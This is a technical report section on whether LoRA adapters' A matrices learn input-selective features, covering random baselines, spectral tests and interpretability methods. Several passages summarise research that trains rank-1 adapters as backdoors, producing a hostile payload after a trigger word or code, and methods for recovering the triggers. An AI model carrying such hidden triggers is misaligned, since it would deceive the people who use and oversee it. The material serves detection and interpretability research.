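At these settings, A could hardly have moved far from its initialization, A₀. In a layer with 1,536 inputs, a typical entry of an A₀ with unit-norm rows has a magnitude of about 0.026. Training ran for 500 steps at a learning rate that started at 1e-5 and decayed to zero. Even if each step contained four updates, all with the same sign, an entry would have moved by only about 0.01, and the trained A would still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with A₀. Someone who didn't know how A was initialized could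 easily conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the adapter to respond to the pretrained layer's main input directions.

Methods that enlarge A₀ make the trained A more likely to stay close to it. With unit columns at rank 16, a typical entry of A₀ is 0.25. At a learning rate of 1e-4, that entry needs 2,500 steps in the same direction to change by its own initial size, compared with about 90 for a typical entry under the standard initialization.

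When B starts away from zero too, B₀A₀ must be subtracted from BA to isolate what training changed. The difference, BA − B₀A₀, can have rank up to 2r, and its input directions can include those of A₀ even if A never changed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that after training, PiSSA's update was concentrated along the top singular directions of W₀, and MiLoRA's along the bottom ones. They take this as evidence that initialization governs the whole course of training. But they define the update as (α/r)BA, which for these two methods includes B₀A₀, so the concentration would have been strongest at step 0, before any training.

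Computing A₀ from data or pretrained weights also undermines the seed test described earlier. When A₀ is random, similarity between A matrices from different seeds suggests that training moved them in the same way. But PiSSA and MiLoRA give every run on a base model the same A₀, whatever the seed or task. Paischer and colleagues found that EVA's directions barely depend on batch size or order, so EVA runs start almost identically on the same data and differently on different datasets. Even without training, EVA's A matrices would therefore be similar across seeds and different across tasks, as one would expect if A had learned its task.

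The resemblance can extend to individual rows. If EVA computes A₀ from mathematics problems, the rows of A₀ point along the directions in which the model's activations on those problems are largest, and mathematical text may well produce the strongest responses before any training. That selectivity would be real and come from the fine-tuning data, but it would reflect the inputs the layer received, not anything the adapter had been trained to do with them.

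Gradient-based starts are harder to interpret because the gradient depends on the loss. LoRA-One's B₀A₀ is close to one compressed step of full fine-tuning, so it is reasonable to say that its A₀ already contains something learned. But in the small example above, a modest increase in what the task required of a high-variance input turned A₀ towards that input. A row taken from a gradient may therefore reflect the task, the main directions of Σ, or both.

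Separating these possibilities requires A₀. Anyone with the base model can recompute PiSSA's A₀ from its weights. Recomputing EVA's also requires a sample of the fine-tuning data, and LoRA-GA's requires the data, the loss and the scaling constant. If a developer publishes only the trained adapter, an outsider can't recompute A₀ for EVA or LoRA-GA, and so can't subtract it from the trained A to see what training added.

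## Reading A as a detector of particular inputs

A rank-1 adapter reduces each input x to a single number, a·x, where a is the read vector. Researchers often describe such an adapter by collecting the text on which that number is largest, looking for what the passages have in common, and calling the read vector a detector of that feature. This is sometimes right, since adapters trained to respond to one trigger word usually acquire a read vector that points towards that word. But a·x also includes the random initial vector's response to the input, and some adapters change a model's behaviour without detecting anything in particular.

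### Labelling read vectors

Ward and colleagues trained their rank-1 adapter for five epochs on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model, yet it closed 73–90% of the performance gap between that model and a fully fine-tuned version on three reasoning benchmarks, so the adapter as a whole learned something useful.

To find out what the 448 read vectors respond to, Ward and colleagues recorded each vector's activations over the whole training set and kept the 64 contexts with the largest values. GPT-5-mini described what each set of contexts had in common, using at most ten words, and graded how well the description fitted. It rated 22% of the vectors, or about 99, as cleanly monosemantic, meaning that every example fitted one specific description. The examples Ward and colleagues selected include one vector that responded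 to the token "Wait", one that responded to single-letter variables in mathematics, and one that responded to position numbers in the names of molecules.

For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the first 60 neurons of each MLP in the unadapted model. These neurons were monosemantic about as often as the read vectors, but the read vectors more often received labels related to reasoning, such as mathematical symbols or the statement of an answer.

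Neurons are a sensible baseline for how interpretable a component is, but pretraining shaped them, so they don't show how an untrained read vector would score. The comparison doesn't include an untrained A, and untrained directions can also get plausible labels, so it is unclear how much of the 22% comes from training. The difference in categories doesn't resolve this, because read vectors and neurons take their values at different points in the network, and on reasoning transcripts even a random read vector would respond mostly to whatever directions are strong in the model's activations.

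The procedure also favours finding a detector. The prompt to GPT-5-mini described each neuron as one that "looks for some particular" thing, although it allowed the answer that the examples had no clear common theme. The 64 contexts come from a dataset of roughly 10 million tokens. If a read vector's responses followed a normal distribution, the 64 largest would make up only about 0.01% of its total squared response. A label based on them could be accurate yet describe almost none of what the adapter does on ordinary text.

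Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. This network re-expresses each set of values as a combination of a few features from a larger learned dictionary. GPT-5-mini rated 62% of the resulting features as cleanly monosemantic, which is a much better score, but the experiment lacks the same control. Random projections preserve much of the structure in a model's activations, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs of 448 untrained read vectors might also find clean features.

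Two experiments tested whether the components affect the model's output. Setting components to zero had the largest effect in layers 44 to 46 and 62, and removing all the MLP components left the model worse than the base model on one of the three benchmarks. But zeroing a component removes both its read vector and its write vector, and a random read vector paired with a trained write vector could have just as large an effect. Steering the model with the adapter's directions was inconclusive. A noticeable effect required more than 50 times the normal activation size, and the model then tended to backtrack repeatedly. Ward and colleagues suspect that automatic labels often miss a feature's true role.

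### Adapters trained to respond to a trigger

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 rank-1 adapters whose correct labels they knew in advance. Each adapter modified a single matrix in Qwen3.6-27B, the up_proj of layer 42, and was trained to produce a fixed payload after one trigger. In 32 of them the trigger was an ordinary word. For example, a sentence ending in "Norway" had to lead to "rage, hate, destroy". In the other 16 the trigger was a three-digit code.

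The training data also contained ordinary sentences, other adapters' triggers and, for the code adapters, near misses that differed from the trigger by one digit, so the adapters had to be selective. On held-out prompts, the word adapters produced their payload after 97.7% of triggers and 2.0% of control sentences. The code adapters did so after 95.3% of triggers, 4.5% of near misses and 0.1% of the other adapters' codes.

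These rates show that the adapted model is selective, but they don't fully establish that a is. The MLP multiplies each output of up_proj by a gate computed from the same input, so the write vector b could favour hidden units whose gates open mainly on the trigger. In principle, the adapter could then be selective even if a were random. Examining a directly gives better evidence.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write text whose activations align with any direction it is given. They gave it each read vector, generated 16 short texts, and counted how many contained the trigger. For comparison, they searched 10 million passages of web text for the 16 that aligned best with the vector.

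| Read vectors | Generated texts that name the trigger | Web passages that name the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Word triggers | 69% | 49% |
| Three-digit codes | 0% | 5% |

The web search covered only half of the word adapters, so the first row doesn't compare the two methods exactly, but it does show that the result for words doesn't depend on the text generator. For 28 of the 32 word adapters, at least one generated text named the trigger, and for 22 at least half of them did. At most 2% of the generated texts matched a different adapter's trigger, and texts generated from random directions never matched. An untrained read vector is essentially a random direction, so this experiment has the kind of control the labelling study lacked.

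The 69% figure is an upper bound. The sign of a is arbitrary, so the experimenters tried both and kept the one whose texts named the trigger more often. Pooling the texts from both signs gives 35%, so those from the discarded sign almost never named the trigger. Somebody who didn't already know the trigger would have to work out which set of texts was about it.

The result for codes probably reflects a weakness of the text generator. About a quarter of the texts it generated for these vectors contained a number, but the wrong one, and in a separate test it often failed on features for formatted digits. The code vectors had moved away from random directions. Across the web passages, their best cosine with any activation averaged 0.219, compared with 0.275 for the word vectors and 0.065 for random directions.

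A read vector can also respond to things other than the trigger. In an earlier run, De Schamphelaere and colleagues placed all the trigger words in the same sentence frame. The read vectors then tended to produce texts that named the payload instead. The vector for "lighthouse", for example, produced texts about volcanoes, and only 5 of 16 vectors recovered their trigger. Giving each trigger sentences from its own domain raised this to 22 of 32, but 20% of the texts for word adapters still named the payload. This is probably because the adapter also processes the payload's tokens during training, so their inputs enter the gradient for a along with the trigger's. With the domain-specific sentences, some read vectors may also respond to a topic, such as travel in Scandinavia, and not only to the word.

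*TokenScanner* (2026), a method for finding backdoors in adapters for image generators, offers a simple explanation for why one repeated trigger has this effect. Each training example adds the product of an output gradient and an input to the update. The trigger's inputs vary with context but share a mean direction, so contributions along that direction accumulate while the rest partly cancel. The trained adapter then responds to any token in proportion to that token's alignment with the trigger's mean. However, this explanation applies to the update as a whole, rather than to A specifically. At rank 1, the response to an input depends only on the vector *a*, apart from any gate, but at higher rank B can also make the response selective.

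### Conditional behaviour from a constant vector

An adapter doesn't always need to detect particular inputs. Wang, Engels and colleagues studied adapters that make a model generalise in surprising ways in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). In one task, a model trained only to choose risky options later described itself as risk-seeking. They put a rank-64 adapter on one MLP matrix of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the pairwise cosines between these vectors were close to 1, ignoring sign.

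The adapter therefore added a vector along nearly the same line whatever the text. A single vector extracted from the adapter and added at every token reproduced part of the effect, although less reliably. Wang and colleagues also trained vectors directly, without an adapter, and these did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks with no backdoor. In two of those tasks, they added the vector only at the code names the model had to learn about, so the vector's position may still matter.

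The high cosines have two possible explanations, with different implications for A. B may have one dominant output direction, in which case the size and sign of the added vector can still depend on the input. Alternatively, the inputs may share a large common component, to which A responds the same way each time. Taking absolute values hides the difference between these cases. Wang and colleagues describe the adapter as adding a vector "(conditionally)".

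An untrained A is already good enough when all inputs share a common component. Suppose half of every input's squared length in the running example lies along one shared direction and the rest varies. By a calculation made for this report, the best B can combine the sixteen outputs of a random A into a vector whose direction is fixed and whose size varies by only about 25% between tokens. At rank 64, the variation falls to about 12%. Training A could reduce it further, but A's rows would not be detecting particular inputs, since every input has the shared component.

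Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor into a model, so that it chose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding a vector at the final token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, was enough to produce this behavior with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. They suggest that the vector changes what the final token attends to, so that the pretrained attention layers detect the trigger. Restoring the original attention queries at that token removed the effect, which supports this explanation.

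The experiment shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, though not that the LoRA adapter for this task worked that way. So if an adapted model behaves differently when a trigger appears, we can't conclude from this alone that the adapter's A responds to the trigger.

### Sending inputs to the right adapter

Some systems keep a library of adapters for different tasks and choose among them for each token, without training a separate classifier. They depend on each adapter responding most strongly to the kind of input it was trained on, so they test whether adapters trained without a deliberate trigger are selective.

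The earliest of these methods is Arrow. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su et al., 2024) applied it to 256 adapters of rank 4. Arrow represents each adapter by its top singular direction, the input direction to which BA responds most strongly. At rank 1, this is the read vector scaled to length 1. For each token and layer, Arrow uses the four adapters whose directions have the largest absolute dot products with the input. On ten tasks outside the training set, this gave an average accuracy of 66.6% with Phi-2, compared with 64.8% for averaging all 256 adapters. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 64.4% and 61.9%.

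Ostapenko and colleagues also checked the underlying assumption on 5,000 examples by dividing the length of the correct adapter's output by the length of a randomly chosen adapter's output. They report that this ratio was always positive, but presumably mean that it was above 1, since a ratio of lengths can't be negative.

The later *SpectR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) tests A more cleanly by replacing the single direction with all r singular input directions, weighted equally. These directions span the row space of A, so the score is the length of the input's projection onto that space, and B doesn't affect it as long as B has full rank. Fleshman and Van Durme trained rank-8 adapters for nine tasks on each of four models and counted how often the correct adapter was among the four highest-scoring adapters for a token.

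| Model | Arrow | SpectR | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 48.3% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3B | 49.6% | 53.6% | 44.4% |
| Phi-3.5B | 49.9% | 55.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-8B | 49.6% | 54.4% | 44.4% |

SpectR picked the correct adapter for 70–75% of tokens from DBpedia, but for under 30% of tokens from the paraphrase task MRPC on three of the four models. The averages across tasks are more informative, because high accuracy on one task could simply mean that its adapter scores highly on everything. If the scores didn't depend on the input, the same four adapters would be picked every time, and the average over the nine tasks would be exactly 4/9, or 44.4%. The actual averages were 8 to 11 points higher, which is good evidence that the row spaces of these ordinary adapters had become somewhat selective for their own training data. The effect is weak, though perfect accuracy per token isn't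 a fair target, since many tokens could come from any of the datasets. Telling news articles from sentence pairs also requires much less selectivity than detecting a specific concept.

An adapter can also detect its own kind of input when A is untrained. In *SEQR*, Fleshman and Van Durme chose among adapters that share a frozen random A by picking the one with the largest rescaled output BAx. The method factors each B into a matrix Q with perpendicular unit columns and an r × r matrix R. Q doesn't change lengths, so the length of BAx equals the length of R(Ax). Since every adapter receives the same Ax, the choice depends only on R.

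Choosing adapters this way retained 93.5% of the accuracy obtained with the correct adapter for each task, compared with 90.9% for Arrow and 67.5% for averaging all the adapters. The selectivity must have come from B, which learned to amplify some combinations of A's random outputs more than others. This is possible only above rank 1, because at rank 1 R is a single number, so two adapters that share a frozen read vector respond most strongly to the same inputs.

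Attributing selectivity to A is therefore safer at rank 1 than at higher ranks, where even the individual rows of A are somewhat arbitrary. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by converting each update to a standard form, using a QR decomposition followed by a singular value decomposition, before predicting from the weights what an adapter does. However, the resulting input directions depend on B as well as A, so a label for one of them describes the whole update. Labelling is harder still when one adapter combines several behaviours. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a single rank-16 adapter on seventeen triggers, but it learned only seven of the behaviours, and an earlier version of their text generator recovered four of those seven triggers from the singular directions.

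### Separating the initial response from the learned one

Liao and Yu's split of the adapter's output also works for a single row a of A with initial value a₀:

a·x = a₀·x + (a − a₀)·x

The first term comes from initialization and the second from training. A small displacement can have a large effect because a₀ has its length spread over thousands of directions, while training can concentrate the displacement in one.

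A row of A that stays close to its initial value isn't necessarily unselective. The figures here are original calculations for the running example. A row of A₀ has length 0.577, so its typical response to a given unit direction v is 0.577/64, or about 0.009. If training adds a component of length 0.1 along v, the row's cosine with its initial value is still 0.577/√(0.577² + 0.1²) = 0.985, so by the usual measures it has hardly moved. But its learned response to v is 0.1, about 11 times the typical initial response. At a learning rate of 1e-4, a row can move that far in about 16 Adam steps in a consistent direction.

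The ratio of 11 to 1 applies to an input that lies entirely along v. Real inputs contain much else, and a₀ responds to all of it. For an input of length 64, the comparison depends on how closely the input aligns with v:

| Cosine between x and v | Learned part | Typical size of the initial part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 (chance) | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.58 |
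| 1 | 6.4 | 0.58 |

The learned part becomes larger than the initial part once the cosine with v exceeds about 0.09, when less than 1% of the input's squared length lies along v. A token needs a much higher cosine to appear in a list of top examples. If a₀'s responses follow a normal distribution, the initial part alone will give 64 tokens in a dataset of 10 million a response above about 2.5. A token that contains the learned feature typically needs a cosine of about 0.39 with v to match them. If the feature usually appears more weakly than that, the top 64 contexts will consist mostly of tokens that a₀ happened to respond to strongly, even though the row did learn to respond to v.

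Ranking the same tokens by the learned part alone would solve this problem. Unrelated tokens then produce responses of about 0.1, and a token with a cosine of only 0.1 produces 0.64, more than any of 10 million unrelated tokens would typically produce. The ranking shows what training added to the row, but not what the row now responds to most, since the model still uses the sum of both parts. This ranking also requires the initial values or the random seed that produced them.

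A large learned part may not be selective either. If v is a direction that all inputs share, such as the mean activation, training adds nearly the same number to the row's response to every token and hardly changes the order of those responses.

The same split gives a rough lower bound on how far the read vectors of De Schamphelaere and colleagues moved. Their word vectors reached an average best cosine of 0.275 with some activation in the web text, while random directions reached only 0.065, and displacement must account for the difference. If the vectors began with LoRA's standard length of 0.577, the displacement must have been at least about 0.12 long, even if it pointed exactly at the best-matching activation. A vector that moved only this far would still have a cosine of about 0.98 with its start. The true displacements were probably larger, because no single activation is likely to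 match what a vector learned from many different sentences. But the published cosines alone are consistent with a trigger detector that still looks much like its random start.

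## Random baselines for testing whether A is input-selective

A row of A can get a convincing label even if it has learned nothing, because random directions often get convincing labels too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how often this happens. They represented 624,712 sentences from four text collections as vectors, using the last layer of the language model BERT without fine-tuning. For each direction, they took the ten sentences from one collection that had the largest dot products with it. Two annotators, who didn't know whether the sentences were top-scoring or a random sample, looked for a property that at least three of the ten shared.

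| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring for one of the model's own coordinates | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top-scoring for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sample | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong for coordinates and random directions, covering nearly seven of the ten sentences on average. An untrained row of A is a random direction, so most untrained rows would probably pass a test this loose.

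Two properties of the pretrained model explain the result. Sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to have something in common. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes with the collection. For one coordinate, the top sentences from a question site were questions about what songs mean, while those from Wikipedia began with dates. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

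Automatic labels have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A larger model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained originals. Features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

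That difference is of little use for judging an adapter. An untrained A receives activations from a pretrained model, so even a random row can pick up abstract features learned in pretraining. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random start score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

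*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general remedy. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on B versions of the system that lack the mechanism in question, and computing

p = (1 + number of those versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

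In one example, the paper trained simple classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from BERT's activations. The classifiers beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

A fully random network is too broad a control for an adapter. To isolate what training added to A, the control should change only A and leave the pretrained model intact.

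### Five baselines, from weak to strong

| Baseline | What it shares with the trained adapter | What it rules out if the trained A does better |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws of A | Pretrained model, texts, labelling procedure | Any random A would have scored as well |
| The adapter's own A₀ | Also the particular random draw | The adapter started with this structure |
| A₀ plus a random displacement matched to Σ | Also the displacement's size and its split between strong and weak input directions | A merely turned towards common inputs |
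| Frozen-A retraining | A₀ and the training data | B alone makes the adapter selective |
| Same-seed training on scrambled or unrelated data | A₀, optimiser and number of steps | Any training would have had this effect |

Each new random draw takes little compute once the layer's inputs are stored, because it needs only a matrix multiplication. Labelling takes more work, but even one untrained set would have been a useful comparison for the 448 read vectors that Ward and colleagues labelled. Since 22% of those vectors got a clean label, a gap of about six percentage points between the trained and untrained sets would be distinguishable from chance variation. Claims about individual rows also need a correction for the number of rows, since about 22 of 448 untrained rows would pass a test at the 5% level.

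Each trained row of A can be compared with the same row of the adapter's own A₀. If a trained row responds strongly to legal text, fresh random draws show how often random rows do the same, while A₀ shows whether that row already did before training. When A₀ is computed from data or pretrained weights, as in EVA or PiSSA, it is the right baseline rather than fresh random draws, because it could easily be more selective than they are before the first training step.

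Neither of these baselines rules out the possibility that the trained A has simply turned towards the main directions of Σ. One test is to write the displacement in terms of Σ's principal directions and flip the sign of each component at random, using the same flips for every row. The flipped displacement has the same size, the same singular values and the same average squared response to the layer's inputs. The flips change the particular combination of directions, which is where a learned feature would be.

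*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows how much the choice of random directions matters. It tests a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The paper compares the vector's effect with that of 320 directions of each of three kinds, all scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

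| Directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Number exceeding the steering vector's 4.23 | Typical cosine with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random within the top eight principal directions of the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Rebuilt from the same example pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The steering vector looks exceptional against uniformly random directions, but it has only a small lead over the rebuilt ones. Part of the reason is that many rebuilt directions resemble the original, as the last column shows. All four that beat it had a cosine above 0.80 with it. A control can therefore be too similar to the vector being tested, and Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines along with the test.

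The same applies to the sign flips. If the displacement is spread evenly over 400 principal directions, a flipped copy typically has a cosine of 0.05 with the original, and the comparison is informative. If 70% of its squared length lies along one direction, the cosine has an absolute value of at least 0.4, and the control can't distinguish a learned feature from that direction. The displacement would then consist mostly of a common input direction, which casts doubt on a specific label.

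Frozen-A retraining instead tests whether the adapter's selective behaviour requires a trained A. If an adapter with a frozen random A also responds only to the trigger, the behaviour is no evidence about A. This baseline is most useful above rank 1, where B alone can make an adapter selective.

Training on other data from the same seed takes the most compute of these baselines and controls for the most. The best version keeps the inputs and breaks their link to the desired outputs, because text from another source would also change Σ. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, used such a control for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The control run used the same prompts and answers but swapped the "better" and "worse" labels in a random half of the pairs. The runs used full fine-tuning, without adapters.

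The real run learned to prefer the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the control stayed at chance with 51%, but the two updates were almost equally concentrated in their strongest directions. The cosine between updates did distinguish real runs from the control. It was 0.084 between two real runs with different seeds, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. The two real runs shared only 16% of their pairs, while the control used all of the first run's pairs, so shared data can't explain why the real runs' updates were more similar. This is modest evidence, since it comes from only one control run on one model.

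### What the singular values of A can show

Someone who has only the trained A can still check whether its singular values look random. The figures in this subsection are original calculations for the running example, not measurements. An untrained A has sixteen singular values between about 0.54 and 0.61. Suppose training adds one learned direction, so that

A = A₀ + θuvᵀ

where v is an input direction of length 1, u is a list of sixteen numbers of length 1 that spreads the change over the rows, and θ is the size of the change.

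*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) proves that such a change affects the largest singular value of a big random matrix only if it exceeds a threshold. For an m × n matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, give the scale of this threshold as σ(mn)^(1/4). Here that is 0.0090 × 16, or about 0.14. Above it, the largest singular value s is approximately given by

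s² = (θ² + mσ²)(θ² + nσ²)/θ²

| Size of the learned change θ | Largest singular value of A | A's response to v, relative to an untrained A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.14 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 14 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 28 |

An A can therefore respond to v four times as strongly as an untrained one and still have ordinary singular values. The random matrix A₀ masks the change because θ = 0.14 is only 6% of its Frobenius norm of 2.31.

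The formulas assume very large matrices, so the cut-off for a test should come from simulated random matrices of the same shape. When Ahnouch and Elaachak used the theoretical upper edge as the cut-off for 128 × 128 matrices of pure noise, it flagged 12.9% of them instead of the intended 5%. In the running example, the 5% cut-off is about 0.616, so even a change of 0.2 would be borderline.

Subtracting A₀ makes the test much more sensitive. If θuvᵀ were the only change, A − A₀ would have a single nonzero singular value, and any nonzero θ would be visible. But training also adds noise. After 1,000 steps of size 1e-4 with random signs, the noise in each entry of A − A₀ has a standard deviation of about 0.0032, which puts the threshold at about 0.05. After 100 such steps, the threshold is about 0.016.

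When A₀ is unavailable, testing a direction v chosen in advance is also better than testing the spectrum. For a suspected trigger word, v could be the average activation at that word minus the average over all tokens, scaled to length 1. An untrained A maps a given unit vector to a 16-dimensional vector of length about 0.036 ± 0.006. A learned change of 0.14 raises the length to about 0.145, far outside that range. The choice of v must not depend on A, and the test needs comparison words with a similar vᵀΣv to rule out a general turn towards strong input directions.

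The standard uniform initialization also lets us estimate how far A moved, though not in which direction, without access to A₀. Every entry of A₀ lies between −1/64 and 1/64, so training must have moved any entry outside that range. If the movements are roughly normal with standard deviation δ, the share of entries outside the range is about 26δ, which is 2.6% when δ = 0.001 and 8% when δ = 0.0032. The estimate works only for the uniform initialization, and weight decay would bias it downwards.

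At rank 1, A has a single singular value, the length of the read vector, so there is no spectrum to test. A length well above 0.577 shows that training changed the vector, but either random drift or a learned feature could have lengthened it. Counting the entries outside the range still works, and so does the test with a direction chosen in advance.

### Comparing updates from different seeds

Another test needs only the finished updates of two adapters trained for the same task from different random starts. If A never moves from its random start and B takes one gradient step, the update is proportional to GA₀ᵀA₀, which is approximately G projected onto the row space of A₀ and rescaled. If both runs have the same G but independent starts, the cosine between their updates averages about r/d_in, or 0.0039 in the running example.

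Training B for longer can change this value only within a limit, because each row of BA lies in the row space of A. The cosine between two updates therefore can't exceed the largest cosine between a direction in one row space and a direction in the other. For independent random row spaces, that limit is about 2√(r/d_in), or 0.125 here. A cosine clearly above the limit means that either the initializations of A were not independent or A moved similarly in both runs.

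*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) reports results for rank-16 adapters trained on the query and value matrices of seven image classifiers, in layers with 768 inputs. Updates trained on the same model and task with different seeds had a mean cosine of 0.424. This is well above both the expected cosine of 16/768, or 0.021, and the upper limit of about 0.29 that would apply if each A had stayed at its independent random initialization.

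The cosine of 0.424 between runs with different seeds would be strong evidence that A moved if each run had started from a different A₀. But Watanabe and colleagues don't state whether the seeds changed A₀ or only other random choices, such as the order of the images. If every run started from the same A₀, similar B matrices would be enough to produce this cosine, even if A never moved. This ambiguity doesn't affect their main result, because the seed comparison was a reference value for a different question, whether adapters for different models interfere when added together. Ban and Ji, who did vary A₀ and compared the A matrices directly, found little similarity.

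Even a high cosine from independent starts could come from the Σ that both runs share, so the necessary control is a pair of runs on different data. Altaf compared the top sixteen output directions of fully fine-tuned updates in this way, using a score on which random subspaces get 0.02 to 0.04:

| Model | Same kind of data, different seeds | Different kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.26–0.32 | 0.20–0.22 |
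| SmolLM2-360M | 0.34–0.51 | 0.12–0.13 |

On Qwen, about two thirds of the agreement above chance remained when the data changed, so most of it was not specific to the data. On SmolLM2, only about a quarter remained. Repeating this comparison for the input directions of A − A₀, with independent starts, would show how much of A's learning depends on the task.

### Spectra of the whole update

Public adapters usually come without A₀ and with only one seed, so most large surveys must use the trained weights alone. Ahnouch and Elaachak audited 26 public adapters with 684 adapted matrices, from six model families including RoBERTa, LLaMA and the speech recogniser Whisper. They asked how many singular values of each update were larger than expected by chance. For each matrix, they built 999 comparison updates by shuffling the entries of the adapter's factors, then corrected for testing several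 singular values at once.

The median matrix had one surprising component, although most of the adapters had a rank of 8 or 16. Retaining 95% of the sum of the squared singular values required a median of three components. On the paraphrase task MRPC, adapters of rank 1, 8, 16 and 64 had medians of 0, 1, 1 and 2.5 surprising components per matrix.

The zero at rank 1 results from how the test works. A rank-1 update has only one nonzero singular value, the product of its two vectors' lengths, and shuffling a vector's entries doesn't change its length. Every shuffled copy therefore ties with the original, so the p-value is exactly 1, as the audit reports. The test would give this result even if a rank-1 adapter contained a perfect trigger detector.

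At higher ranks, a surprising component doesn't show that A learned anything. If A is still at its random start, A₀A₀ᵀ is close to one third of the identity matrix, so the singular values of BA are about 0.577 times those of B, to within about 6%. Whenever a few output directions dominate the gradient, the columns of B point in similar directions, which gives BA a dominant singular value. Shuffling each column separately destroys that alignment, so the original looks surprising by comparison. An adapter trained with A frozen could therefore produce the audit's typical result.

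Applying the same shuffle to A alone would remove B from the test, but it would miss a feature learned by only one row, because shuffling preserves each row's length. A dominant singular value in A could still reflect a common input direction.

Ahnouch and Elaachak tested a version of their procedure that compares matrices with plain Gaussian noise. This version detected at least one component in 9% of Gaussian matrices, close to the intended rate, but also in 98% of random matrices with uneven rows and 44% of those with heavy-tailed entries. Trained factors can easily have such irregularities, so a Gaussian baseline alone would produce many false discoveries.

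Altaf found a related problem in studies that describe updates by their rank. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was fully fine-tuned, 97% of the update's singular values were at least 1% as large as the biggest, compared with 99.6% for noise. The update looks almost random by that measure, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The baseline for a LoRA update should be a product of two random factors with the same rank. A full 4096 × 4096 noise matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024, so any rank-16 update would look very concentrated in comparison.

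A weight update can easily be more concentrated than noise. The difference between two released OLMo 2 checkpoints that didn't share an initialization had a stable rank of 0.077, as a fraction of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for a real fine-tuning update and 0.336 for noise. Training on text with its words in random order gave the most concentrated updates, although a model can learn little from such text beyond word frequencies. A concentrated update may therefore show only that training took place.

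A spectrum like that of a random matrix is equally weak evidence that a factor learned nothing. In *BQ-LoRA*, Park and Lee (2026) trained adapters whose A and B entries are all +1 or −1, with a separate number, starting at zero, that sets the strength of the update. They compared the largest singular values of 960 trained A and B matrices with those of random sign matrices of the same shape. All were within 5% of the random average, and the average ratio of trained to random was 1.000 or 1.001 for each of the four adapted models.

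The sign adapters did learn, since their training loss fell. On Qwen2.5-7B, they also scored about 3 points higher on benchmarks than QLoRA, which trains ordinary adapters on a compressed model. They may have scored higher partly because they damaged the original model less. They fitted their training data less closely than QLoRA did and changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text much less.

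By the same kind of calculation with the threshold formula as before, training could flip about 2,000 of the 65,536 entries in a 16 × 4096 sign matrix to line up with a single input direction before the largest singular value showed any effect. Park and Lee use the random-looking spectra to bound how strongly an adapter can act in any one direction. The spectra are good evidence for that bound, but they don't establish that the signs of A stayed random.

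### A protocol for testing a claim about A

1. Write down the claim before looking at any top-scoring texts. It should name the layer, the direction, the inputs that the direction responds to and the score that will measure the response. Above rank 1, individual rows depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, so the claim should concern the row space or a direction fixed in advance.

2. Recover A₀ from a checkpoint saved at step 0, from the random seed and software version or, for a computed start, from the weights and data. In the running example, the cosine between two unrelated matrices is typically 0.004 in size, so a much higher cosine with the trained A confirms that the recovered A₀ is the right one. Check the numerical precision too. In 16-bit bfloat format, steps of 1e-5 are too small to change about three quarters of the entries of a standard A₀, while B can still move away from zero.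 Altaf lost a first round of full fine-tuning runs to this kind of rounding, which left 77–98% of the weights unchanged.

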